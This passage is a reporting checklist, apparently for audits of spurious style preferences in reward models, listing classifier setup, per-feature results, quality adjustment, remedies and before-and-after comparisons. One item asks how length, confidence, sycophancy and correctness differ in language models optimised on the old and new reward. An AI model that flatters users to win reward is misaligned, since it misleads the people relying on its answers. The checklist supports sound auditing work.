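- the type of classifier, how the auditor split the prompts, the held-out accuracy with its interval, the method behind the p-value, and any margin set in advance;
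- the result for every feature and source, including those that looked balanced, and the total number of tests;
- the measure of quality, its estimated reliability, and the conditional difference after adjusting for it;
- the remedy in enough detail to reproduce, including the effective sample size or the checks on rewritten responses, and every correction strength the auditor tried;
- a new classifier's result on unused pairs, and the results for untargeted features before and after the repair;
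- the reward model's accuracy before and after on prompts that do and don't call for the style, its choices on counterfactual pairs alongside people's, and the standard deviation of its scores;
- the starting language models, how the auditor optimised them, and how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness differ between the old reward and the new one;
- the features and checks that the auditor left out, with a conclusion no broader than the rest, such as "no shift in these six features" instead of "no shift".
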